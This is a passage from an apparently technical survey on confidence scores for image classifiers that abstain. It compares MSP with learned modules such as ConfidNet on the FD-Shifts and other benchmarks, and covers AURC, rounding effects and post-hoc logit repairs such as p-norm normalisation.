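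## Benchmarks that test learned modules and softmax confidence side by side

People who design a confidence score usually also choose the datasets and measures for testing it. The original papers on DeVries and Taylor's branch, ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers used different combinations of datasets and measures, so their results don't show how the three methods compare.

Jaeger and colleagues were the first to put all three into one benchmark, FD-Shifts, with maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the baseline. They concluded that no method from the literature consistently beats MSP across a realistic range of failures, although the learned modules did win some individual tests.

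### How FD-Shifts works

FD-Shifts uses six image datasets, including the familiar CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The other three are closer to real use: iWildCam has camera-trap photographs of wild animals, CAMELYON has tissue slides that may show a tumour, and BREEDS has ImageNet photographs in 13 broad groups.

The benchmark tests each score on up to four kinds of image:

- Matched test images come from the same source as the training images.
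- Corrupted images are CIFAR pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five strengths.
- New subclasses are unseen varieties of a known class, such as a breed of ape that was missing from the training set. Slides from another hospital also count.
- New classes are images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, so every answer is wrong.

In tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues exclude the images from known classes that the classifier gets wrong, so that giving those images low confidence no longer lowers a method's result.

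They compared twelve scores on convolutional networks and nine on Vision Transformers (ViTs), but tested the learned modules only on the convolutional networks. Most results are averages over five training runs, with ten runs for CAMELYON and two for BREEDS.

### A worse classifier can have a better failure AUROC

Failure AUROC measures how well a confidence score separates a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. A module trained together with the classifier can change which predictions are wrong, and so change the labels used to score it. Jaeger and colleagues point out that such a method can even score higher by causing extra errors that are easy to detect.

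In the toy case of ten ranked predictions, errors at ranks 7 and 10 give a failure AUROC of 0.875 and an AURC of 0.058. Suppose joint training makes the classifier get the prediction at rank 9 wrong too, while every score stays the same. Seven correct predictions and three errors make 21 pairs, and the scores put 20 of them in the right order. Failure AUROC rises to 0.952, although the classifier is worse and the scores are no better. AURC also rises, to 0.079, but a higher AURC is worse.

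Jaeger and colleagues therefore made AURC their main measure. It accounts for both the errors a method prevents and the errors it detects. It also works for any confidence score, unlike measures that need a full set of class probabilities.

### Results on matched test images

The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for the convolutional networks. The last column is for MSP computed from class probabilities averaged over 50 Monte Carlo dropout passes.

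| Dataset | MSP | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor's branch | Deep Gamblers' reserve | MSP, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 143 | 95.8 | 101 | 52.6 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 8.30 | 9.71 | 11.0 | 7.79 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 5.04 | 33.8 | 4.08 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 89.8 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.22 | 5.39 | 5.23 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.81 | 7.27 | 5.68 | 4.75 |

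ConfidNet beat single-pass MSP on CAMELYON and CIFAR-10, and beat it by a negligible margin on SVHN. DeVries and Taylor's branch beat MSP only on CIFAR-10, where it had the lowest AURC of all twelve scores. Deep Gamblers' reserve beat MSP on CAMELYON and CIFAR-10.

ConfidNet had its best result on CAMELYON, where its AURC was half that of MSP. Both methods used the same classifier, so the whole gain came from better ranking (a failure AUROC of 95.6% against 89.2%). A different confidence formula would not have helped, because the task has two classes, and entropy and the maximum logit had the same AURC as MSP (10.1). ConfidNet must have used information that the class probabilities did not contain. Deep Gamblers had an even lower AURC, partly because its classifier was more accurate (96.3% against 94.0%).

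The branch's win on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence that its confidence score is better, because its failure AUROC was 93.7%, the same as MSP's. Its classifier was 0.4 points more accurate, but even that difference may not come from the branch, since Jaeger and colleagues trained the MSP classifier with dropout and the branch's classifier without it.

On iWildCam, the classifiers were wrong on about 24% of the images. A random ranking would have an AURC of about 240 and a perfect one about 31, so ConfidNet's 143 is roughly midway between them. Jaeger and colleagues see this as a failure to generalise to more complex data. The shorter training schedule seems an unlikely cause. ConfidNet trained for only eight epochs here, compared with 220 on CIFAR, but iWildCam has more images and the batches were smaller, so it still received about 65,000 weight updates, against 86,000 on CIFAR. All three learned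 outputs did badly on this dataset, and the cause remains unclear.

Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger, later criticized AURC using a CIFAR-10 example in which it ranked a learned method, Deep Gamblers' reserve, too low. But the choice of measure does not seem to explain the results above. AUGRC, calculated from the accuracies and failure AUROCs that Jaeger and colleagues also report, ranks MSP, ConfidNet and the branch in the same order as AURC on four datasets. On BREEDS and SVHN, MSP and ConfidNet tie, and the branch is still last.

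### What 50 passes buy

Corbière and colleagues reported that ConfidNet had a better failure AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on both CIFAR datasets. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result but found that dropout had the better AURC.

| Dataset and score | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, MSP over 50 passes | 75.5% | 87.5% | 67.0 |
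| CIFAR-10, ConfidNet | 94.3% | 94.2% | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10, MSP over 50 passes | 94.5% | 94.1% | 5.23 |

On CIFAR-100, averaging the 50 passes prevented about 200 errors among the 9,000 test images. ConfidNet was better at detecting its classifier's errors, but that classifier made more of them. Among the twelve scores, ConfidNet ranked first by failure AUROC and sixth by AURC.

The repeated passes require up to 50 times the computation for each image, though running the layers before the first dropout layer only once saves some of it. ConfidNet with a copied encoder needs about two passes. On CIFAR-10, the extra passes lowered AURC by only 0.09 compared with ConfidNet, which hardly justifies the added computation. On CIFAR-100, single-pass MSP (70.2) already outperformed ConfidNet.

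Dropout averaging can also worsen results on unfamiliar data. For a ViT on CAMELYON slides from other hospitals, AURC was 62.5 and accuracy 83.4% with one pass, compared with 304 and 60.5% with 50 passes. The two versions used different training settings, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

### Different classifiers behind the scores

ConfidNet performs worse than MSP on CIFAR-100, but this result depends on which classifier is used for MSP. Jaeger and colleagues used held-out images to decide, separately for each score, whether to train the classifier with dropout. On CIFAR-100, they selected a classifier without dropout for MSP, which had 75.1% accuracy, and one with dropout for ConfidNet, which had 73.3%.

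Elsewhere, the paper reports MSP results for a CIFAR-100 classifier with 73.26% accuracy, which appears to be the one used with ConfidNet. On that classifier, MSP has an AURC of 77.4, clearly worse than ConfidNet's 72.7. The same correction on iWildCam raises MSP's AURC only from 62.3 to 69.0, still far below ConfidNet's 143. When the two methods are compared on the same classifier, ConfidNet therefore has the lower AURC on four of the six datasets, counting the tiny difference on SVHN.

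Users who can train a new classifier should choose the best complete system, which on CIFAR-100 was MSP without dropout, while users with a fixed classifier should compare scores on that classifier. For the second group, FD-Shifts contains more evidence in favour of ConfidNet than its headline result suggests, but also one very bad failure.

No such correction is possible for DeVries and Taylor's branch, because the branch trains together with its classifier. On CAMELYON, that classifier was 89.7% accurate, compared with 94.0% for the ordinary one, so the hints may have lowered its accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues did not report MSP for the branch's networks, saying they had found no interesting synergies.

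Jaeger and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly. They tried four to seven payoffs for Deep Gamblers on most datasets, but for ConfidNet and DeVries and Taylor's branch, the only choice they list for each dataset is whether to use dropout. DeVries and Taylor chose their hint budget using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and tissue slides might need a different one.

Poor reimplementation seems a less likely explanation. The reimplemented Deep Gamblers had an error rate of 0.54% at 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.66% in the original paper, mostly because the classifier was better. The ConfidNet results come from the last training epoch because picking the best epoch on only 1,000 held-out images was too noisy and gave worse results.

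Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that their convolutional networks were small by the standards of the time. They used a small custom network for SVHN, VGG-13 for the CIFAR datasets, and ResNet-50 for the other three datasets. It is therefore unclear how the learned modules would perform on the more accurate ViTs. A ViT with 98.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would leave a module even fewer errors to learn from.

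### Corrupted images, new subclasses and new classes

The next table gives AURC × 1,000 on a selection of the harder tests.

| Training set and test images | MSP | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor's branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new subclasses | 69.5 | 144 | 100 |
| BREEDS, new subclasses | 175 | 176 | 179 |
| CAMELYON, new subclasses | 143 | 132 | 282 |
| CIFAR-100, new subclasses | 230 | 232 | 241 |
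| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 290 | 327 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10, new classes from SVHN | 429 | 427 | 420 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from SVHN | 533 | 552 | 617 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from TinyImageNet | 321 | 285 | 338 |

FD-Shifts has 23 tests, including the six with matched images. ConfidNet had a lower AURC than MSP in 10 of the 23, a higher one in 12 and an equal one in 1. The branch's AURC was lower than MSP's in 4, higher in 18 and equal in 1. These tests share classifiers and datasets, so they are not 23 independent trials, but the difference between the two modules is still fairly clear.

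AURC can make differences on new classes look smaller than they are. When a CIFAR-10 classifier also receives SVHN images, about three quarters of its predictions are wrong by definition, so even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 409. MSP is 20 above that minimum, and the branch is about 12 above its own minimum. With CIFAR-10, then, the branch had an advantage on the kind of test that DeVries and Taylor designed it for. But when trained on CIFAR-100, it lost to MSP by a wide margin on the same SVHN images.

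Here too, MSP is not always the best fixed formula. When TinyImageNet supplied the new classes for CIFAR-100, the maximum logit had an AURC of 270, better than MSP and both modules. But on the matched CIFAR-100 images it was much worse than MSP (87.6 against 70.2), though the classifiers again differed.

A threshold also becomes less reliable on unfamiliar images, whichever score it uses. Jaeger and colleagues used Geifman and El-Yaniv's SGR method to choose a threshold on ConfidNet's score that should keep the error rate on CIFAR-100 below 15%. The error rate stayed below this limit on matched images but exceeded it as the corruption grew stronger. This is expected, because SGR's guarantee does not cover corrupted images.

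### Confidence that rounds to exactly 1

Jaeger and colleagues also found that limited numerical precision often puts MSP at a disadvantage. When they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space, MSP's ranking became much worse. Returning to the usual 32 bits did not fully solve the problem.

The cause is rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the largest softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads the others by about 17. All predictions with larger leads get the same confidence, whether the lead is 18 or 30. This happens at a lead of about 8 with 16 bits and about 37 with 64 bits.

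The table shows how many predictions rounded to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and how MSP performed with 32 and 64 bits.

| Classifier and dataset | Rounded to 1 | Failure AUROC, 32 / 64 bits | AURC × 1,000, 32 / 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 85.85 / 94.90 | 3.48 / 0.95 |
| ViT, BREEDS | 52.6% | 88.88 / 94.35 | 4.56 / 1.89 |
| ViT, SVHN | 47.2% | 83.55 / 88.14 | 8.76 / 5.48 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 90.10 / 90.29 | 14.95 / 14.23 |
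| Convolutional, SVHN | 17.3% | 92.81 / 92.87 | 4.90 / 4.85 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.73 / 93.73 | 5.62 / 5.62 |

Rounding affects ViTs most because they are more accurate and more confident. On CIFAR-10, it lowers MSP's failure AUROC by nine points, which is more than ConfidNet gained over MSP on any dataset in its original paper. A new score could therefore appear to beat MSP on a ViT only because it doesn't round.

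For the convolutional networks, 32-bit precision does little harm to the results, so rounding error probably does not explain the early wins of the learned modules. But 16-bit precision raises MSP's AURC on CIFAR-10 from 5.62 to 8.35, which would make ConfidNet's 5.32 look like a large improvement.

The fix takes very little extra computation. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax, as they did for their own results, or dividing them by a constant first.

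Tied scores also complicate the calculation of AURC. Jaeger and colleagues found that the published code of Geifman and colleagues put tied predictions in an arbitrary order, which adds noise. In Corbière and colleagues' code, the selective risk dropped to zero below the lowest coverage that a threshold could reach, which favours scores with many ties at the top, as MSP can have. Older AURC figures may therefore be too high or too low.

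### Medical images and a wider range of data

Two other groups reached similar conclusions with different data. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six binary and multi-class medical datasets. None of the advanced methods consistently beat the softmax baseline on test images from the same distribution as the training data. They add that better calibration or out-of-distribution detection does not necessarily improve the detection of ordinary errors.

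Medical images are a useful test of abstention because a doctor can review the doubtful cases. ConfidNet's large gain on CAMELYON, the medical dataset in FD-Shifts, shows that a learned module can help on a medical task, but across six medical datasets no advanced method was reliably better. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a later medical benchmark, *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023), for a similar finding, that no score beats MSP across all sources of failure.

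*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison, covering 18 methods on 44 datasets that include tabular data as well as images. Earlier studies had used at most seven methods and ten datasets. The methods include ConfidNet, SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers, Self-Adaptive Training, ensembles and plain MSP, as well as versions of SelectiveNet and Self-Adaptive Training that rank inputs by MSP.

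Unlike FD-Shifts, they fix a target coverage and use separate held-out data to find the threshold that should produce it. They then check the error rate among answered inputs, whether actual coverage matches the target, whether a method rejects one class far more often than another, and how it behaves on out-of-distribution inputs. Comparing rejection rates across classes matters in the loan example, because a system could have a low overall error rate while refusing to decide on most of the applicants who would default.

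No method was clearly best, and most differences between methods were not statistically significant. That doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, since a test across all 44 datasets can miss a real advantage on a few of them. But methods that need more computation should have to show a benefit. If a second network brings no detectable gain on average, MSP is the sensible default, and a user who wants ConfidNet should first show that it helps on their own data.

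### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons support the conclusion that no learned module reliably beats MSP. They give less support for ranking MSP above ConfidNet, because the two often perform about equally on matched test images.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier provide the most direct evidence. They reused the FD-Shifts setup with 22 scores and four training sets, trained networks in three ways (following ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor, and Deep Gamblers), and computed every score on each network. They could therefore compare MSP with the learned output on the same classifier, which removes the main weakness of the earlier comparison.

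Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then looked for the group of scores that did not differ significantly from the best one in a statistical test. For the ordinary errors of the convolutional networks, the leading scores were MSP, an entropy-like formula called GEN, and the learned confidence outputs, and all of these stayed in the leading group under a stricter version of the test. The learned outputs were therefore competitive with MSP but not demonstrably better. For the ViT, they name only GEN and MSP as leaders.

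On out-of-distribution images, the leading scores they name are all fixed formulas, some based on the logits and others on distances or angles between the network's internal features. This result is unfavorable for DeVries and Taylor's learned branch, which was designed mainly to detect such images.

ConfidNet's approach also had mixed results with CLIP as the classifier. The image-only predictor of Lafon and colleagues beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

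MSP has also remained a strong baseline for video. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise human actions from video and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves. They compared MSP with entropy, the maximum logit and a related score called energy. MSP had the lowest AURC on two of four datasets and was within one point of the lowest (× 1,000) on the other two. Their baselines did not include ConfidNet or the branch. Their method improves the training, partly by creating artificial failures, but still uses MSP as the confidence score.

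A learned module of another design has also outperformed softmax confidence in recent tests. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a second model, or metamodel, that estimates how uncertain a classifier of network traffic is. On one dataset of attacks, its three variants had failure AUROCs of 0.923 to 0.925, against 0.895 for both softmax confidence and entropy. On another, they had 0.924 to 0.926, against 0.911. The variants differ in their inputs. The one labelled "Prob", which presumably uses class probabilities, did about as well as the two that use explanations of the classifier's decisions.

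## Repairing the confidence of pretrained classifiers from their outputs alone

The benchmarks use maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the baseline, but it works badly on some popular classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL labels 85.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If it abstains on images with low MSP, its error rate on the remaining images never falls below 5%, and at low coverage the error rate rises as the threshold gets stricter. By contrast, a Vision Transformer with 87.1% accuracy reaches 2% error while still answering 61.9% of the images.

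Galil and colleagues surveyed 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that EfficientNet-V2-XL had the lowest failure AUROC. Cattelan and Silva then looked for a formula that could repair the confidence of classifiers with low failure AUROC using only their logits. With their best formula, EfficientNet-V2-XL reaches 2% error at 55.3% coverage.

### Centre, divide and take the largest

The formula replaces MSP with a score that takes three steps to compute.

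1. Subtract the mean $\mu$ of the logits from every logit.
2. Divide the results by their $p$-norm, $\|v\|_p = \bigl(\sum_j |v_j|^p\bigr)^{1/p}$.
3. Take the largest of the resulting numbers as the confidence score.

In one line, the score is

$$g(x) = \max_k \frac{z_k - \mu}{\|z - \mu\|_p}$$

The predicted class stays the same because these steps preserve the order of the logits. The score measures how far the top logit stands out from the rest. Doubling every logit of an input would raise its MSP but leave this score unchanged. A larger $p$ gives the largest logits more weight relative to the many small ones.

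Cattelan and Silva try each whole number from 0 to 10 for $p$ and keep the one with the lowest AURC on held-out images. If none beats MSP on those images, they use MSP instead.

The formula also works without access to the logits. The logarithms of the softmax probabilities equal the logits minus a constant, and subtracting the mean removes that constant. So an interface that returns the probability of every class is enough, as long as it doesn't round small probabilities to zero.

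With two classes, however, the formula cannot rank inputs by confidence. If the logits differ by $d$, centring turns them into $d/2$ and $-d/2$, so the score is $2^{-1/p}$ for every input. The system has to use MSP instead.

### Normalised AURC

AURC depends on accuracy, so it cannot show directly whether EfficientNet-V2-XL ranks its predictions worse than a less accurate classifier does. Cattelan and Silva therefore rescale it:

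$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{R - \text{AURC}^*}$$

Here $\text{AURC}^*$ is the AURC of a perfect ranking, and $R$ is the error rate at full coverage, which is also the expected AURC of a random ranking. The normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 1 for a random one. In the toy case of ten predictions, the AURC is 0.058, $\text{AURC}^*$ is 0.031 and $R$ is 0.2, so the normalised AURC is about 0.16.

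Like normalised AURC, failure AUROC allows comparisons across classifiers, but it can rank confidence scores differently from AURC. Normalised AURC always ranks scores for a fixed classifier in the same order as AURC, so tuning for one also tunes for the other. It also weights the most confident errors heavily, as AURC does.

### Results on 84 classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tested their formula and more than 20 alternatives on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They tuned on 5,000 labelled images and tested on 45,000, and repeated this with ten random splits. The table gives normalised AURC for EfficientNet-V2-XL and for VGG16, an older network with 71.6% accuracy.

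| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature fitted for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Negative entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Maximum logit after $p$-norm division | 0.169 | 0.202 |

The plain maximum logit is the worst score for both networks, but dividing it by the $p$-norm makes it the best for EfficientNet-V2-XL. That network's failure AUROC also rises from 77.3% to 87.4%, so the gain doesn't come only from AURC's weighting. On VGG16, no score improves meaningfully on MSP.

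Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably. Across all 84, the $p$-norm formula lowered normalised AURC by an average of 0.069. A temperature tuned for AURC lowered it by 0.058, and one fitted for calibration lowered it by 0.037. The logit margin, which has nothing to tune, lowered it by 0.055. These averages count the gain as zero wherever a formula brought no real improvement.

The exact value of $p$ hardly matters, since fixing it at 6 for every classifier gave an average gain of 0.068. The labelled images are therefore needed mostly to decide whether to replace MSP at all, which may explain why so few are enough. With 500 of them, one for every two classes, the $p$-norm formula still gave an average gain of 0.067, while the gain from the tuned temperature fell to 0.052. On CIFAR-100, fewer than 100 were enough.

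After the repair, a classifier's AURC depended almost entirely on its accuracy. Without the repair, someone building a system that abstains might have had to choose between an accurate classifier and one that ranked its errors well. This trade-off largely disappeared on ImageNet, so it makes sense to pick the most accurate classifier and repair its confidence score if necessary.

The study includes no learned confidence modules, so it can't show whether ConfidNet would beat the repaired score. It does show that MSP can be too weak a baseline. A module that lowered EfficientNet-V2-XL's normalised AURC from 0.440 to 0.250 would improve greatly on MSP but still perform worse than a formula with one tuned parameter.

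### Too little confidence

The classifiers that the formula improved most were underconfident, and classifiers with many very high MSP values tended to rank their predictions well. These results contradicted Cattelan and Silva's initial expectation that the formula would work by correcting overconfidence. Large logits push MSP towards 1, and they had thought that inputs with unusually large logits might be the ones a network gets wrong.

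Underconfidence is especially harmful when a network spreads small probabilities over many clearly wrong classes. With 1,000 classes, there may be hundreds of these, and together they can lower MSP more than the one plausible alternative does. In EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and below add twice as much to the denominator of MSP as the second-ranked class. In the $p$-norm, their combined weight is only about 2% of the second-ranked class's. A low temperature and the logit margin also reduce the influence of small logits, which explains why all these repairs help the same classifiers.

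The likely causes are label smoothing and mixup, which Zhu and colleagues found harmful to failure prediction. Cattelan and Silva did not test this directly, but their results for two versions of MNASNet, which share a design but differ in width, suggest that architecture is not the main cause. The narrower version had a normalised AURC of 0.183 with MSP, and the formula did not improve it. The formula lowered the wider version's score from 0.327 to 0.183.

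Gogulapati describes simple confidence scores as hard to beat once classifiers are trained well. This holds for VGG16, but "trained well" can't just mean accurate, since EfficientNet-V2-XL is 14 points more accurate and its MSP is a much worse confidence score. The quality of the probability estimates that training produces seems to matter instead. When those estimates are good, MSP is already close to the score that Chow's rule requires, so a simple formula has little to correct.

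Better calibration on average does not ensure the best ranking of predictions by confidence. Fitting the temperature for calibration reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 13.1 to 3.0 points, by far the smallest of any method, but improved ranking only about half as much as the $p$-norm formula did.

### Whether a temperature can change the ranking

Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax, can change how predictions are ranked by confidence. In the table above, a tuned temperature more than halved the normalised AURC of EfficientNet-V2-XL. This conflicts with the claim by Corbière and colleagues that temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged. Rabanser also lists it among methods that preserve the order of scores, though he allows for rare exceptions.

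The claim is true for two classes. If the logits differ by $d$, MSP is $1/(1 + e^{-d/T})$, which rises with $d$ at every temperature. With more classes, MSP depends on the distance from the top logit $z_{\hat{y}}$ to each of the others:

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \hat{y}} e^{-(z_{\hat{y}} - z_j)/T}}$$

Changing $T$ changes how much each rival class counts, which can reverse the confidence ranking of two inputs. The table shows an example with five classes.

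| Logits | MSP, $T = 1$ | MSP, $T = 0.5$ | Logit margin | $p$-norm score, $p = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −10, −10, −10) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.893 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.65 | 0.93 | 2 | 0.999 |

The input with logits (2, 1, −10, −10, −10) has one strong rival class, and the input with logits (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) has four weak ones. At $T = 1$, the four weak rivals together have more probability than the strong one. Lowering the temperature reduces the weak rivals' probability faster, and below about $T = 0.72$ the strong rival has more probability than the four weak ones combined.

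Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, accept that such reversals can happen but argue that they are very rare, because the scores of two inputs are equal only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak because, in the example, the scores are equal only at $T = 0.72$ but the order stays reversed at every lower temperature. How common reversals are depends on how many pairs of inputs change order between $T = 1$ and the chosen temperature, and on EfficientNet-V2-XL many evidently do.

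How much a temperature helps also depends on what it is tuned for. Tuning it for calibration lowered the network's normalised AURC to 0.351, while tuning it for AURC lowered that figure to 0.196. An overconfident network needs a temperature above 1 for good calibration, but Cattelan and Silva found that the best temperature for ranking was generally below 1.

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, demonstrated the same effect on artificial data drawn from four overlapping clouds in a plane, using the best possible linear classifier. Multiplying its logits by 0.1, 1, 2 or 4 changed the risk-coverage curves of MSP, entropy and the Gini index without changing any predictions. They also proved that as the multiplier grows, the rankings given by all three scores approach the ranking given by the logit margin. A comparison of softmax scores can therefore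 depend on the arbitrary scale of a network's logits, which doesn't affect the logit margin's ranking.

### Damaged images, new photographs and unknown classes

Cattelan and Silva tested whether a repair tuned on ordinary images also works on unfamiliar ones. They tuned $p$ only on undamaged ImageNet images, then tested it on ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, and on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that its creators collected by following ImageNet's original procedure.

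The repair still helped on damaged images and on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 with 80.8% accuracy on ordinary images fell to 58.9% at the second of five damage levels. By abstaining, it could get back to 80.8% while answering 52.3% of the damaged images with MSP, or 58.6% with the $p$-norm formula. On ImageNetV2, where its accuracy was 69.8%, the formula raised coverage from 76.2% to 78.7%. These figures assume that the user can find the right threshold for the new images, which would require labels for some of them.

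Across all 84 classifiers, gains on ImageNet carried over to similar gains on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. Every classifier's normalised AURC was worse on ImageNetV2, but by about as much as expected from the drop in accuracy.

Neither set contains unknown classes. Liang and colleagues mixed ordinary images with damaged ones and with images from classes the classifier had never seen, and counted every answer on an unknown class as an error. They tested the logit margin and a variant, the geometric margin. A network's last layer computes each class's logit from the features using a separate weight vector for that class. The geometric margin divides each logit by the length of its weight vector, so that large weights alone can't give a class a high score, and then subtracts the second-highest score from the highest.

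One test used EVA, a classifier with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet, on a mixture of 50,000 ordinary images and 17,256 images of unknown classes. The error rate at full coverage was about 34%. With MSP and most other scores, the error rate rose sharply at low coverage, almost to that level. The two margins did well. The only other score that avoided this rise was based on the nearest training examples, and it was very sensitive to its settings.

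In the artificial dataset, rejecting points with a small margin removes those near the boundaries between classes, while MSP tends to reject points near the centre, where all four classes meet. Small random shifts push many points just across a boundary, and the margin detects these errors. Much larger shifts mix the classes so much that the margin loses its advantage at high coverage.

The logit margin is not a safe replacement for MSP everywhere. It did worse than MSP on VGG16, and the four ImageNet classifiers that Liang and colleagues used all had more than 85% accuracy. The margin seems best suited to recent networks whose MSP performs poorly, and a small labelled sample can show whether it suits a given network.

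### The gap to a perfect ranking

Even a repaired score falls short of a perfect ranking. Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap at coverage $c$ as a perfect ranking's accuracy on the answered inputs minus the system's accuracy. For a classifier with overall accuracy $a$, a perfect ranking is right on every answered input up to coverage $a$ and has accuracy $a/c$ beyond that. In the toy case, the system is right on 6 of the 7 inputs it answers at 70% coverage, so the gap is 14.3 points. At 90% coverage, both rankings are right on 8 of 9, so the gap is zero. The average gap over all coverages equals the excess AURC.

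They bound the measured gap by the sum of five terms:

$$\hat{\Delta}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

- **Label noise** ($\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$) covers errors that no classifier could avoid, because the input doesn't fully determine the label.
- **Approximation error** ($\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$) covers errors on answered inputs that the best possible classifier would avoid.
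- **Ranking error** ($\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$) is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong inputs, compared with answering those on which this classifier is most likely to be right.
- **Sampling noise** ($\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$) comes from measuring on a finite test set, and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples.
- **Practical flaws** ($\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$) include imperfect training and inputs that differ from the training data.

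The paper's formula for approximation error doesn't quite match its verbal definition. With two classes, the formula gives zero whenever the classifier predicts label 1, even if label 0 is far more likely, a problem the verbal definition avoids. The terms also overlap, as Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge, so they don't divide the gap into exact shares.

For a fixed classifier, a better confidence score can reduce only the ranking error. Suppose every prediction has an 80% chance of being right and nothing in the inputs distinguishes the right ones from the wrong ones. At 50% coverage, a perfect ranking would have 100% accuracy, but any real score would have about 80%. This gap of 20 points remains even though the ranking error is zero. There may therefore be less room to reduce VGG16's remaining normalised AURC of 0.184 than it appears.

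### When recalibration cannot help

Recalibrating confidence scores with a strictly increasing function preserves their order, so it doesn't change the gap. Histogram binning, which assigns one value to all scores within an interval, can even widen the gap by creating ties.

Rabanser and Papernot conclude that closing the gap requires methods that reorder predictions, and they recommend ensembles or scores computed from hidden features. But a post-hoc formula can also reorder predictions if it uses the full set of logits. The $p$-norm formula does this, and it clearly improved the ranking on most of the 84 ImageNet classifiers.

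With only two classes, a confidence formula that uses only the classifier's outputs can barely change how predictions are ranked. A better ranking has to come from information beyond those outputs, as it did for ConfidNet on the CAMELYON slides.

In experiments on CIFAR-100 with three networks, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-Adaptive Training reduced the gap slightly, and an ensemble of five networks reduced it most. The temperature result is consistent with the one on EfficientNet-V2-XL, because they used ordinary temperature scaling, which is tuned for calibration rather than AURC. The ensemble's gain may come partly from better accuracy, since excess AURC depends on accuracy. The ensemble also takes five times the computation of a single network.

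They also varied the other sources of error. Larger networks had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, and stronger image damage widened the gap on CIFAR-10. They tested Gemma 3, Google's family of language models, on multiple-choice exam questions, using MSP on the first token of each answer. Going from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and lowered excess AURC from 0.107 to 0.082. For the smaller model, excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. They sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably includes questions that are merely hard.

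Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network on a ResNet-18's features to predict its errors, and compared the squared error of these predictions with that of $1 - \text{MSP}$. As the classifier trained, the small network's advantage barely changed on CIFAR-10 but grew considerably on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, even with temperature scaling. This suggests that the features contained information about errors that MSP missed. But better calibration can also lower squared error without changing the ranking of inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how much a learned module would improve abstention.

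### What the repair costs

None of these formulas requires retraining the classifier. The $p$-norm formula has one parameter to tune, and the margins have none. Each needs only a few operations on the logits, which take almost no time compared with running the network.

The main requirement of these methods is labelled data. Choosing $p$ takes fewer than 500 labelled images on ImageNet, and setting the threshold takes more. A threshold with a guarantee strictly needs its own labelled set, as it does with a learned module. The logit margin has nothing to tune, but a careful user would still need some labels to check that it beats MSP.

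The formulas differ in how much access to the classifier they need. The geometric margin requires the weights of the last layer, and the $p$-norm formula requires the probabilities of all classes. The logit margin requires only the two largest probabilities, because the difference between their logarithms equals the difference between the corresponding logits, so it can work with an interface that returns only a short list of likely classes.

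## Small probes on the hidden features of frozen models

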